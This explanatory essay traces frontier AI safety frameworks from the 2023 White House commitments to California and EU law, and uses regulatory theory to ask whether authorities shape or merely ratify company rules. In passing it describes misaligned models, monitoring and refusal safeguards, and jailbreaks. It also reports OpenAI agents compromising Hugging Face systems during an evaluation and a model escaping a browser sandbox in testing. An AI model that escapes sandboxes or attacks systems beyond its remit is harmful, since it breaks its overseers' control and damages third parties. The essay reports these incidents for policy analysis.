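# From the 2023 White House AI commitments to legal duties to publish frontier safety frameworks

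## What a frontier safety framework is, and the main dates from 2023 to 2028

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI company sets out how it will test its frontier models for severe risks, which results will require action, and what action it will take. Frontier models are general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023. Anthropic, which makes Claude, published the first one that September. By December 2025, eleven other developers had published their own, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

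Frontier safety frameworks began as voluntary promises. In July 2023 seven AI companies made safety commitments at the White House. That October, ahead of a British summit on AI safety, OpenAI (2023) reported on its progress with those commitments and on the framework it was developing. Since January 2026, a California law has required the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. The European Union has comparable rules, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, says in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that company frameworks served as a foundation for this regulation. This does not settle whether public authorities changed what a framework must contain or gave legal standing to what companies had already chosen.

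Companies had their own reasons to write these documents. The abilities that make a model useful can also make it dangerous. A model that helps a biologist troubleshoot an experiment may also help someone make a weapon, and one that finds software flaws for a defender can find them for an attacker. Developers learn how far such abilities go mostly by testing a model once it exists, when commercial pressure to release it is already strong. With a framework, a company decides at least part of its response beforehand. Anthropic also hoped that other companies would draw on its example.

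### The parts of a framework

The twelve frameworks differ a good deal, and some lack one or more parts. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains them all and is fairly easy to follow.

A framework starts by listing the risk areas it covers. OpenAI tracks three: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. To qualify, an area must have a plausible and measurable route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be one that nobody could cause in the same way without frontier AI, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in 2025 because it did not fit these criteria. Google DeepMind does cover manipulation, while Cohere, which sells models to businesses, concentrates on nearer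 harms such as malware and discriminatory output. A risk left off the list has no threshold, so it triggers no action under the framework.

For each area the company then sets capability thresholds, stated levels of dangerous ability at which it requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets two. A High capability "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm", and a Critical capability could open "unprecedented new pathways". In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Most companies word their thresholds this way, which leaves room for argument over what counts as "meaningful". xAI, the developer of Grok, has instead used a numerical threshold, accepting the risk of releasing a model that answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry.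 An outsider could check that more easily, but it measures how often the model fails to refuse rather than how much it could help someone who got past the refusals.

Evaluations test whether a model has reached a threshold. Before each covered release, OpenAI runs automated tests, with scores fixed in advance that indicate the model may have reached one. If the results leave doubt, OpenAI can order a "deep dive", such as probing by human experts or a study in a biology laboratory. The main difficulty is that tests can understate a model's abilities if it refuses tasks or lacks tools. OpenAI therefore tests a version that almost never refuses, connects it to the best supporting software available, and still treats the result as a lower bound. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders, then weighs all the evidence and decides whether the model has reached the threshold.

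When a model crosses a capability threshold, OpenAI plans to guard against malicious users by training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring use, and limiting sensitive functions to people it trusts. The model may also be misaligned, meaning that it pursues harmful actions without anyone asking for them. OpenAI plans to address this risk with alignment training, oversight of the model's actions, and limits on what the model can access.

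These measures work only while the developer controls the model's weights, the files that hold a trained model. A thief could run the model elsewhere and train away its refusals, so frameworks require tighter security as capability rises. Google DeepMind grades security in levels based on work by RAND, an American research institute. The company recommends level 4 for a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, but it doesn't promise to reach that level and says the whole field must adopt it.

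Frameworks also set conditions for halting deployment or development when safeguards fall short. Amazon commits not to deploy such a model, and Microsoft commits to pausing development as well. Some companies' commitments depend on what their competitors do. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without them, but only if it announces the change, stays more protective than the rival and does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

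The remaining parts deal with accountability and revision. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees the process. Independent testers examine a model's capabilities only if OpenAI thinks the release warrants it, and only "when available and feasible". Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. OpenAI (2023) called its first framework "a living document", and Anthropic had issued nine versions of its policy by July 2026. Some changes come from practice. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its revision log that in 2024 it finished a round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. The next version of the policy extended the interval to six months.

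### A worked example: OpenAI's Astra

In the summer of 2026, Astra became the first OpenAI model to cross a Critical threshold. For cybersecurity, a model meets that threshold under the framework if it can produce "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" (attacks on flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about) against a wide range of well-protected critical systems without human help. A model also meets it if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. The framework then requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

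On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level of ability in Astra. It moved testing into isolated environments, restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, strengthened the protection of the model's weights, and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) describes further testing. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Those flaws might have been in the model's training data, so OpenAI built a new set from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did well again, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the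 host computer. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

Astra's safeguards went beyond those for earlier models. When tested with attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, it refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI added monitors that can stop a suspicious action, and at first limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company acknowledged that these limits would also block some legitimate defensive work. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company released the model on 3 September with the protections in place.

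So a test result did trigger safeguards, but it is less clear whether it triggered the prescribed halt. OpenAI stopped some frontier training for two weeks and held back a larger training run until 28 August, while smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to both the evidence about Astra and an earlier incident in which OpenAI's agents compromised systems belonging to the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. Astra was not involved in that incident, and it is hard to tell how much of the pause the threshold alone would have produced.

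The 2025 framework also had no finished Critical standard for Astra to meet. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but in mid-August 2026 it still described a revision as future work. OpenAI itself wrote the threshold, interpreted the tests, specified the safeguards and judged them sufficient.

### Promise, code and statute

A voluntary commitment binds a company only as far as the company or the public insists on it. The 2023 White House commitments were voluntary, and Anthropic describes its own policy as "our voluntary framework".

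The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but it sets out one way to comply with the AI Act, which is binding. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code. Meta declined, so it must show by other adequate means that it meets the Act's requirements, according to METR's summary of the laws, updated in July 2026. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these companies, has been able to enforce the rules since August 2026.

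A statute applies whether or not a company agrees to it. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a framework, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The framework must describe the "thresholds used by the large frontier developer", but the law lets the developer choose them.

A company may now have both a voluntary policy and a legally required document, with different contents. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework for the Californian and European requirements and kept its Preparedness Framework to describe its own approach (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic also uses separate documents for legal duties that differ from its voluntary policy.

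### Training operations as a legal trigger

Which companies owe these duties depends mainly on the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (single pieces of arithmetic, such as one multiplication). The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations for a model that is, or will be, deployed in the Union. The three American states set theirs at 10^26, ten times higher, and apply most duties only to companies that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

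A developer with 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second without interruption, would reach 10^25 operations in about twelve days and 10^26 in about 116 days. A model trained on these chips for a month would cross the European threshold but stay well below the American one.

Training compute is only a rough guide to danger, because a model trained with less compute may have a dangerous skill that a heavily trained one lacks. The AI Office can correct for this by exempting a model above the compute threshold or including one below it. The compute threshold helps determine whether a company must have a framework, while the capability thresholds inside the framework determine when the company must act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that it depends on the legal compute thresholds and that the company's voluntary framework does not.

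### Timeline

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | Seven AI companies make voluntary safety commitments at the White House |
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first frontier safety framework |
| 26 October 2023 | OpenAI reports on its commitments ahead of the UK AI Safety Summit |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI publishes the first version of its Preparedness Framework |
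| May 2024 | Sixteen companies agree at the AI Seoul Summit to publish frameworks |
| February 2025 | Governments and companies meet at the AI summit in Paris |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI issues version 2 of its Preparedness Framework |
| July 2025 | The EU publishes its Code of Practice |
| 2 August 2025 | The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin to apply |
| 1 January 2026 | California's SB 53 takes effect |
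| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic's rewritten policy, version 3.0, takes effect |
| 28 May 2026 | OpenAI publishes its Frontier Governance Framework |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office gains the power to enforce the EU rules |
| 3 September 2026 | OpenAI releases Astra, its first model at a Critical threshold |
| 1 January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act takes effect |
| 1 January 2027 | Illinois's SB 315 takes effect, except for its framework and audit duties |
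| 1 January 2028 | Illinois's framework and annual audit duties begin |

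## How to tell public shaping of a rule from public ratification

A public authority shapes a safety framework when its decision changes what the framework must contain or how strict it must be. It ratifies a framework when it gives official or legal standing to content that companies chose and may still change. For example, a legislature shapes coal mines' safety rules if it sets a maximum dust level for every mine. If it instead lets each mine pick its own limit and fines any mine that exceeds the limit it picked, it ratifies the mines' rules.

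The size of the penalty for breaking a rule is a poor guide to who decided its content. Companies can face serious penalties under rules they wrote themselves. American coal companies, for example, draw up their own plans for supporting mine roofs, which a federal agency must approve. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) describe a roof fall that killed one miner and injured another, after which an official of the Vanhoose Coal Company received 60 days in prison for not following the company's plan. Public authorities can also influence a plan's content without legally binding companies. The US Food and Drug Administration publishes non-binding advice on food-safety plans, and in *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) see a risk that companies will treat such advice as binding in practice.

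Shaping and ratifying are two ends of a scale, and most rules lie between them. Black (2001), in *Decentring Regulation*, found that official guides to regulation in several countries already treated state and private regulation as a continuum. An authority may, for instance, list the hazards a company's document must cover but let the company decide which limits to observe. The same minimum standard can also shape the rules of a company that was below it and only ratify those of a company that already exceeded it.

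### Four questions and two tests

Four questions help place a rule on this scale: who chose the topics, who set the standard, who can change the text later, and who can reject it or punish a breach.

An authority can set the required topics loosely or in detail. Massachusetts requires firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to write a plan for using less, and the plan must evaluate "appropriate technologies, procedures and training programs". In its rule on chemical accidents, the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lists eight matters that a plant's operating procedures must cover, from initial startup to equipment inspections. The EPA left much less to the firms, but its list doesn't set how safe a plant has to be.

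Whether a public authority shapes a company's rule or only ratifies it depends on the standard for approval. An authority can set that standard without writing any of the rule. Ayres and Braithwaite suggest that Congress could set such a standard for mine safety by telling the agency to approve only company rules that promise better safety than existing law, or to run its approvals so as to halve deaths and injuries by a certain year.

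If a company can rewrite its document whenever it likes, the authority has in effect given standing to whatever the company writes next. Chrysler had less freedom, because to sell cars in the United States it needed a certificate based on specifications it had submitted itself. It departed from some of them and argued that its cars still met federal emission limits, but a federal appeals court upheld the penalties against it.

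Rejecting a text and punishing a breach of it are separate powers, and an authority may have only one of them. The power to send back a weak draft gives an agency some control over its content, but an agency that can only punish breaches has to work with what the company wrote. Ayres and Braithwaite describe EPA rules on oil spills under which a company wrote its own prevention plan and had an engineer certify it. The agency reviewed the plan only if a spill occurred, but departures from it could cost the company $5,000 a day.

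Punishing breaches can even weaken a plan's content, as Coglianese and Lazer show with an example. Suppose a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will uncover an improvement worth $1 million to it. The expected gain is $100,000, so the firm will plan if planning costs less than that. Now add a 10% chance that planning will uncover a measure that helps only the public, and that a regulator will then force the firm to carry out at a cost of $2 million. The expected loss from that measure is $200,000, so the firm now expects to lose $100,000 plus the cost of planning, and is better off not planning. If planning is compulsory, the firm has a reason to leave the expensive measure out of the plan. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that a regulator who enforces plans must also be able to see how firms arrived at them.

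The four questions mostly concern formal powers. Two further tests help to show whether an authority had any influence.

One test is whether the wording appeared first in a company document. If it did, the authority probably ratified it, but the company may have written those words because an official asked for them. A rule copied from the most careful company can also shape what the others do. Ayres and Braithwaite cite the Uniform Commercial Code, an American model law for business transactions, whose drafters set out to incorporate the best commercial practice. Firms that did not already follow that practice presumably had to change more than those that did.

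The other test is whether companies changed their practice afterwards. The Massachusetts law doesn't require firms to carry out their plans, and it keeps the plans confidential, but about 80% of the facilities in one survey reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. Firms in the state cut their use of toxic chemicals by 41% between 1990 and 1999, which the state attributed partly to the law. But toxic emissions also fell faster than the national average in many other New England states, which had no comparable law. A change in practice is stronger evidence if companies not covered by the rule didn't make the same change. It still doesn't prove that the authority chose the content, since firms in Massachusetts decided which projects to pursue.

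### Three notions from the study of regulation

Scholars named these mixtures long before anyone regulated AI. Braithwaite (1982), in *Enforced Self-Regulation*, began with the problem that governments would never have enough inspectors. One drug company sent three inspectors to its Australian subsidiary twice a year, unannounced, for more than a week at a time. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew when to expect the visit. Companies were better placed to police themselves, but Braithwaite didn't trust them to do it voluntarily.

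Under Braithwaite's proposal, the government would compel each company to write rules for its own circumstances. Citizens' groups could comment on the rules before an agency approved them or returned them as too lenient. Breaking the company's rules would be an offence. The company would also set up an independent inspection group, whose director would face prosecution for failing to tell the agency whenever management overruled the group's directives. Government inspectors would mainly check that this group was independent and tough enough.

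Braithwaite's scheme involves a good deal of public shaping, although he called the results "privately written and publicly ratified rules". The legislature would set minimum standards, and the agency could refuse any rules that fell below them. Ayres and Braithwaite later added the option of default rules, which would apply to any company that did not get its own rules approved and could be deliberately harsh. They also accepted that company lawyers would draft rules to evade the spirit of the law, and had "no satisfactory answer" to this except that businesses look for loopholes under every system. For some hazards they rejected company-by-company rules. They thought the limit on coal dust, for example, should be national, and that a mine unable to meet it should close.

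Management-based regulation is a broader notion, in which the regulator tells firms to analyse their own risks and plan how to control them. Coglianese and Lazer distinguish it from two more familiar approaches, telling firms which equipment or methods to use and telling them what result to achieve. It makes most sense when the government cannot easily measure the result, and when firms differ too much or change too fast for a single technical rule to suit them. Unlike in Braithwaite's scheme, the regulator need not approve the plans in advance, and some laws don't require firms to follow them. Coglianese and Lazer think regulators will usually need to require firms both to plan and to carry out the plan, because firms seldom gain enough from either to do it unprompted.

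The regulator also has to decide how detailed its criteria should be. If they are vague, an inspector has no fair way to judge a plan and may end up accepting the firm's reading of the rules, but very detailed criteria take away the flexibility that justified the approach. A management-based law can therefore fall almost anywhere between public shaping and public ratification.

Co-regulation usually involves a whole industry. Ayres and Braithwaite use the term for rules that an industry association writes and the government oversees or ratifies. Australian supermarkets, for example, negotiated a code for computerised checkouts with a government commission and consumer groups. Customers who were charged the wrong price got the item free, so the code needed little outside enforcement.

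The European Parliament, Council and Commission's *Interinstitutional Agreement on better law-making* (2003) gave lawmakers a larger role. It defined co-regulation as a legislative act setting objectives and entrusting recognised parties, such as businesses or non-governmental organisations, with achieving them. The Commission would check that any agreement between those parties complied with the law. The act could give Parliament and the Council two months to suggest amendments to the parties' agreement or object to it, and had to provide for what would happen if that agreement failed. The three institutions ruled out co-regulation where fundamental rights or important political choices were at stake.

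These labels don't show who decided what. Black found that governments used them in conflicting ways, and that a Canadian guide even said there was "nothing voluntary" about self-regulation, by which it meant professions using powers delegated by the state. Answering the four questions requires looking at the details of each scheme.

### Food-safety plans

American meat inspectors traditionally examined carcasses by sight and smell, which was a poor way to detect dangerous microbes. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) also required meat and poultry plants to write and follow hazard plans, under a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points. A plant works out what could contaminate the food at each stage of production, picks the points where it can control each hazard, and sets a critical limit for each point. A plant that cooks chicken might choose the oven as a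 control point and set a minimum temperature. It must also decide how often to check the temperature and what to do if it is too low, and keep records so that inspectors can see whether it followed the plan.

The USDA and the plants share the choice of topics. The department decided that every plan must contain a hazard analysis, control points, limits, checks and corrective actions, while each plant identifies the hazards in its own process. The plant usually knows these hazards best, but Coglianese and Lazer point out that it has little reason to list one that an inspector would probably miss and that would be expensive to fix.

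The plant also sets most of the standards, because it chooses its own critical limits. Official guides give examples of hazards and responses but don't require any of them. The USDA added its own standards for *Salmonella* and *E. coli*, but it could not rely on these alone, because laboratories can test only a few samples and some meat has to leave the plant before the results arrive. In 2001 a federal appeals court ruled that the *Salmonella* standards exceeded the department's powers, because they partly measured contamination already on the meat when it reached the plant.

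A plant can later revise its plan without prior approval, and it may be a long time before anyone reviews the new version. In 2002, officials at the two largest inspection offices said they might need up to five more years to review all the plans they already had.

The USDA can reject a plan and punish a breach, but only after the plant has started using the plan. Its inspectors can read the plan and its records, take samples and watch the work. Canada, unlike the United States, requires fish processors to get their plans approved before using them, so its regulators can insist on changes first. This puts Canadian regulators nearer the shaping end of the scale.

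The USDA made limited use of its power over the content of plans. It had inspectors in every meat and poultry plant, but they generally lacked the expertise to judge a plan's design and could check only whether the plant was following it. When the department reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000–01, it found significant violations in 44 and incomplete hazard analyses in 42. The department had the authority to reject a bad plan, but for most plants it was closer to ratifying whatever they had written.

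Food did seem to become safer after the change. *Salmonella* in meat and poultry fell by roughly 10% to 60%, depending on the product, and illnesses from seven types of bacteria fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. Coglianese and Lazer caution that these comparisons don't rule out other causes. The USDA introduced the hazard plans and its own bacterial standards in the same year, so the figures can't separate the effect of the rules that plants wrote from that of the standards the government set.

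### Threats to legislate and rules from outsiders

A government can influence a company's rules without writing, approving or enforcing anything. Black distinguishes four ways government can relate to an industry group that regulates itself. Government can require the group to write rules within a set framework, approve rules the group has written, threaten legislation if the group does nothing, or stay out. Black calls the third case "coerced self-regulation".

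The four questions can miss this kind of influence because the companies still choose the topics, set the standard and keep the power to change the text, as they would without government involvement. The evidence therefore has to come from the threat itself. Suppose a minister promises a statute unless companies publish rules on a named hazard, with a stated minimum of protection. If the companies comply, the minister has shaped both the topic and the standard. If the minister demands only that they "do something", the threat may be the reason they published a document, but the companies decided what to put in it. The harsh default rules that Ayres and Braithwaite describe are a more precise threat, because each company can see what it will face if it offers too little.

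Influence of this kind may not last. Wildeford argues in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that an implicit threat of government action gives AI companies a reason to keep their promises, but only while governments and the public are paying attention. When they aren't, a company can withdraw with few immediate consequences. If companies weaken their rules soon after a threat recedes, that is fairly good evidence that the threat had shaped the rules.

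Rules can also originate outside both companies and public authorities, as the idea of frontier safety frameworks did with METR. The absence of a rule's wording from earlier company documents therefore does not mean that a government came up with it. Whether companies had a choice is a more useful test. If they had already adopted the outsider's rule and could still drop it, an authority that recognises the rule ratifies their choice. If the authority imposes the rule on companies that had not adopted it, it shapes their frameworks, even though an outsider wrote the rule.

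Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?* describes how American states have both required and encouraged companies to follow voluntary standards for managing AI risks. The best-known standards come from NIST, a federal agency, and ISO, an international standards body. Colorado's AI Act originally required companies that deploy AI systems to have a risk programme in line with a recognised standard, though a later proposal removed this requirement. Texas instead gives companies a legal defence if they follow a standard, but doesn't require them to. Courts may treat the same standards as evidence of reasonable care even where no statute mentions them.

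Laws that rely on outside standards also make it harder to tell who can change the text. A bill in New York would let the state's attorney general decide which standards qualify besides NIST's, which would give a public official some control over the content. Most of the other bills don't specify who decides. If a law refers to a standard without naming an edition, the body that wrote the standard may be able to change what companies must do by publishing a new edition.

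## The White House commitments of July 2023

On 21 July 2023, leaders of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI joined President Biden at the White House to announce eight voluntary commitments on AI. Inflection was a start-up of about 40 people that made a personal chatbot. In September the White House announced eight more signatories: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple joined in July 2024.

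The official text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, is three pages long. In it the companies promised to:

1. test new models by red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), using both their own staff and outsiders;
2. share information with each other and with governments about dangerous abilities and attempts to get around safeguards, through a forum that they would set up or join;
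3. protect the weights of unreleased models from hackers and insiders;
4. reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses;
5. develop watermarks or other ways for users to recognise AI-generated sound and images;
6. publish a report on each significant new model, covering its abilities, limitations, safety tests and appropriate uses;
7. give priority to research on societal risks, such as bias and loss of privacy;
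8. build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

The commitment on red-teaming is the most detailed. Companies would draw on independent experts and pay particular attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, the control of physical systems, a model's ability to copy itself, and societal risks such as discrimination. The seventh is much looser. Companies "commit generally" to protecting children and advancing privacy, among other things.

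Where a commitment mentioned particular models, it covered only generative models more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any other model then on the market. Tim Fist, a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, pointed out in CNAS's *NOTEWORTHY* (2023) that a new model no better than GPT-4 would not be covered. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Wang, Huang and colleagues, reports that the White House changed the scope for the September signatories to models more powerful than the signing company's own best. A company whose models trailed GPT-4 might have had nothing to test under the July wording, but its next flagship would be covered under the September wording. The commitments on testing and reporting also applied only to public releases, not to models a company kept for its own use.

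None of the eight commitments includes writing a safety framework. Companies promised to look for dangerous abilities, but not to set capability thresholds or to halt a release if they found any. A company could discover that its model gave real help with a chemical weapon, disclose as much of this as it thought responsible, and release the model without breaking any of the commitments. It would neglect only the preamble's general duty to make products safe before releasing them to the public. Bloomberg Government's *Biden Vows to Stay 'Vigilant' on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards* (2023) noted that companies had to report risks but not eliminate them, and needed no outside group's approval before a release. The Seoul commitments of May 2024 repeated much of the White House list and added thresholds and conditions for halting.

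The companies also remained free to release their model weights publicly. In the accompanying fact sheet, they agreed to release weights "only when intended and when security risks are considered". Paul Scharre, director of studies at CNAS, called this line "a gaping hole". Meta had released its Llama 2 model that week, and a version without the safeguards appeared online within a day.

### A promise until regulation arrives

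The companies said they intended the commitments to stay in effect "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The clause has no end date, so the commitments would continue if no such regulations came. But this was only a statement of intent, and a company could abandon the commitments without breaking the law.

The clause also leaves unclear what would end the promises. It doesn't specify whose regulations count, or what happens if a law covers only some of the eight items. If a state required companies to publish safety tests but had no rule on watermarks, a company might argue that its promise to publish reports had lapsed, while a critic might argue that all eight promises still held because the law covered too little. It is also unclear whether a promise would revive if a government repealed the regulation that had replaced it.

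The administration described the commitments as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" and said that managing the risks would take new laws, oversight and enforcement. Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, told Axios (2023) that legislation was necessary to pay for government experts, to give regulators authority over companies, and "to hardwire these actions so that they're enduring". Taken literally, hardwiring the actions comes close to ratifying the commitments in law. But Zients also told Bloomberg that officials would have to work out a "next round of commitments" as the technology changed, so the administration did not regard the July list as complete.

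### Who wrote the text

The government's public effort began in May 2023, when Biden and Vice President Harris called in the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI and told them that they were responsible for the safety of their products. Ben Buchanan, the White House's special adviser on AI, later said on a Washington AI Network podcast (2024) that officials raised the need for voluntary commitments at the meeting and "then worked with" the companies on them. He said the companies came back in July with the commitments they were prepared to make. Common Sense Media's *White House AI Chief Bruce Reed to Head Common Sense AI* credits Reed, then Biden's deputy chief of staff for policy, with leading the effort across government. The White House also consulted twenty foreign governments.

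The companies had many opportunities to influence the commitments. Bloomberg reported months of behind-the-scenes lobbying. After the May meeting, the companies asked for another on cybersecurity, and the White House held one. Inflection's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that being at the table at the White House meant "we're able to shape the distribution of outcomes". Public accounts don't show who drafted each commitment or whether the companies refused anything officials asked for.

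People outside the industry had a smaller role. The White House held listening sessions with civil rights and union leaders, and Buchanan said the idea of publishing reports on models had come from civil society. But Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory University, objected in Michigan Public's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023) that people with a financial stake in AI were leading the conversation. Victor Menaldo, a political economist at the University of Washington, added that established firms could use such agreements to benefit themselves while newcomers had no say.

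The possibility of legislation may have encouraged companies to sign. A New York Times report in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, *7 tech firms agree to AI safeguards after pressure from White House* (2023), described the commitments as partly an effort "to forestall, or shape" new laws. But Congress was far from agreeing on any rules, and officials had not specified the minimum companies would have to offer to avoid them, so the threat of legislation was too vague to explain what the commitments contained. The linguist Emily Bender suggested to Tech Brew (2023) that the administration had turned to the companies because a split Congress left it little room to regulate, and that it wanted to appear active.

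### Which promises were new

Experts told The New York Times that the companies' practices already reflected the commitments, and the newspaper called most of the rules "the lowest common denominator". Bloomberg reported that the package formalised and expanded some measures that major AI companies were already taking.

Inflection's announcement supports both accounts. *The precautionary principle* (Inflection AI, 2023) uses the present tense to describe red-teaming the company's models, working with outside experts and keeping a public list of its product's limitations. It uses the future tense for information sharing: "We will share key findings". For this company at least, the first and sixth commitments mostly described existing work, while the second seems to have added something.

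Companies also had a commercial reason to protect their model weights. Fist put the cost of training a frontier model at tens of millions of dollars, and a thief who copied the weights would get the model without paying for the training. The commitment could still have changed companies' behaviour by specifying more security than they would have chosen themselves, but it called only for an "appropriately secure environment".

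The commitment to a forum for sharing information is more likely to have changed what companies did. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, the same month as the White House announcement. The timing suggests a connection, though the companies may already have been planning the forum when they agreed to the text. The White House also encouraged several signatories, including Google and OpenAI, to let hackers test their models at the DEF CON convention that August.

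### How well companies kept their word

A year later, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* found that compliance was patchy. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies' safety work, judged that most companies technically met most commitments, but often weakly. The companies had promised to reward outsiders who reported problems. OpenAI's scheme excluded problems with its models, while those of Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. Stein-Perlman thought the commitment was worded so vaguely that even schemes this narrow could comply. Microsoft and Meta also did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, although the White House text lists this ability. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking skills, which could be a precursor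 to self-copying.

Wang and colleagues presented the fullest assessment in 2025 at AIES, an academic conference on AI and society. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the text's own words. The promise to protect weights, for example, became three indicators: cybersecurity practices, a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits on which staff could access the weights. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. The researchers attributed much of the initial disagreement to ambiguous wording in the commitments.

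The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average score of 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but this doesn't fit the company scores it reports.) Eleven companies scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia, and only Anthropic disclosed a programme against insider threats. Some of the eleven hardly develop models, so the promise made little sense for them. Companies did next worst on rewards for outside reports, with an average of 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every risk on the White House list. They were also the only companies to earn the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements that gave a federal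 institute access to their models.

The highest average, 92% for watermarking, is misleading because eight companies that made no audio or image models received full marks. Without those marks, the average across all the commitments would fall to about 50%.

A company with a low score may still have kept its promises, because only the sixth commitment required publication, and a company may have good security reasons for not disclosing how it protects its model weights. A company could also earn a point without doing the job well. The White House had not defined what would be enough, so Wang and colleagues credited steps even where a company's other conduct contradicted them. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children through partnerships with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

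The scores also don't show whether the commitments changed what companies did, because the researchers did not score earlier practice. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for those that joined in September. Both groups had more than 15 months to implement the commitments before the cut-off, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's business practices better. If so, the high scores partly measure how closely the commitments followed what the leading companies already did.

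### The executive order of October 2023

Three months after the July announcement, Biden issued an executive order that imposed a binding duty on companies. It used the Defense Production Act, which Buchanan described as a "wartime authority", to make them give the Commerce Department detailed safety test results before they released a model, but it did not limit what they could develop. Buchanan said this duty was separate from the voluntary commitments and that the government would receive much more than the companies published.

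Buchanan nevertheless expected the duty to report to influence how companies tested their models. The new AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, was writing guidance on topics such as how to check whether a model increases the risk of biological weapons. The department would then base its questions to companies on that guidance. A company that knew it would be asked about a particular test would have a reason to run it. The duty could therefore have given officials some control over how companies evaluated their models, though the companies would still have decided what to do about the results.

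This arrangement did not last long enough to show how much control officials would gain. Buchanan expected the first guidance in July 2024, and the Trump administration rolled back the Biden-era rules in January 2025, according to Data & Society's *Our Statement on the White House's New Approach to AI Oversight* (2026). The order had been in force for about 15 months. A new president could revoke it without a vote in Congress, a weakness Zients had hoped legislation would avoid. The voluntary commitments outlived the order because nobody had formally undone them. The Trump administration later turned to a voluntary arrangement for testing models, and took comments from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on a draft. It had not published the result when Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported on it in August 2026.

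### How much the White House decided

The July 2023 commitments are close to the ratifying end of the scale, although the government probably had some say over the topics. The dangers that Zients listed for Axios included biological threats, cyberattacks, scams and discrimination, and most of these appear in the text. He also said the administration wanted watermarking in place. But the companies influenced the government too. Suleyman recalled that AI companies had themselves raised the danger of biological and chemical weapons with the authorities.

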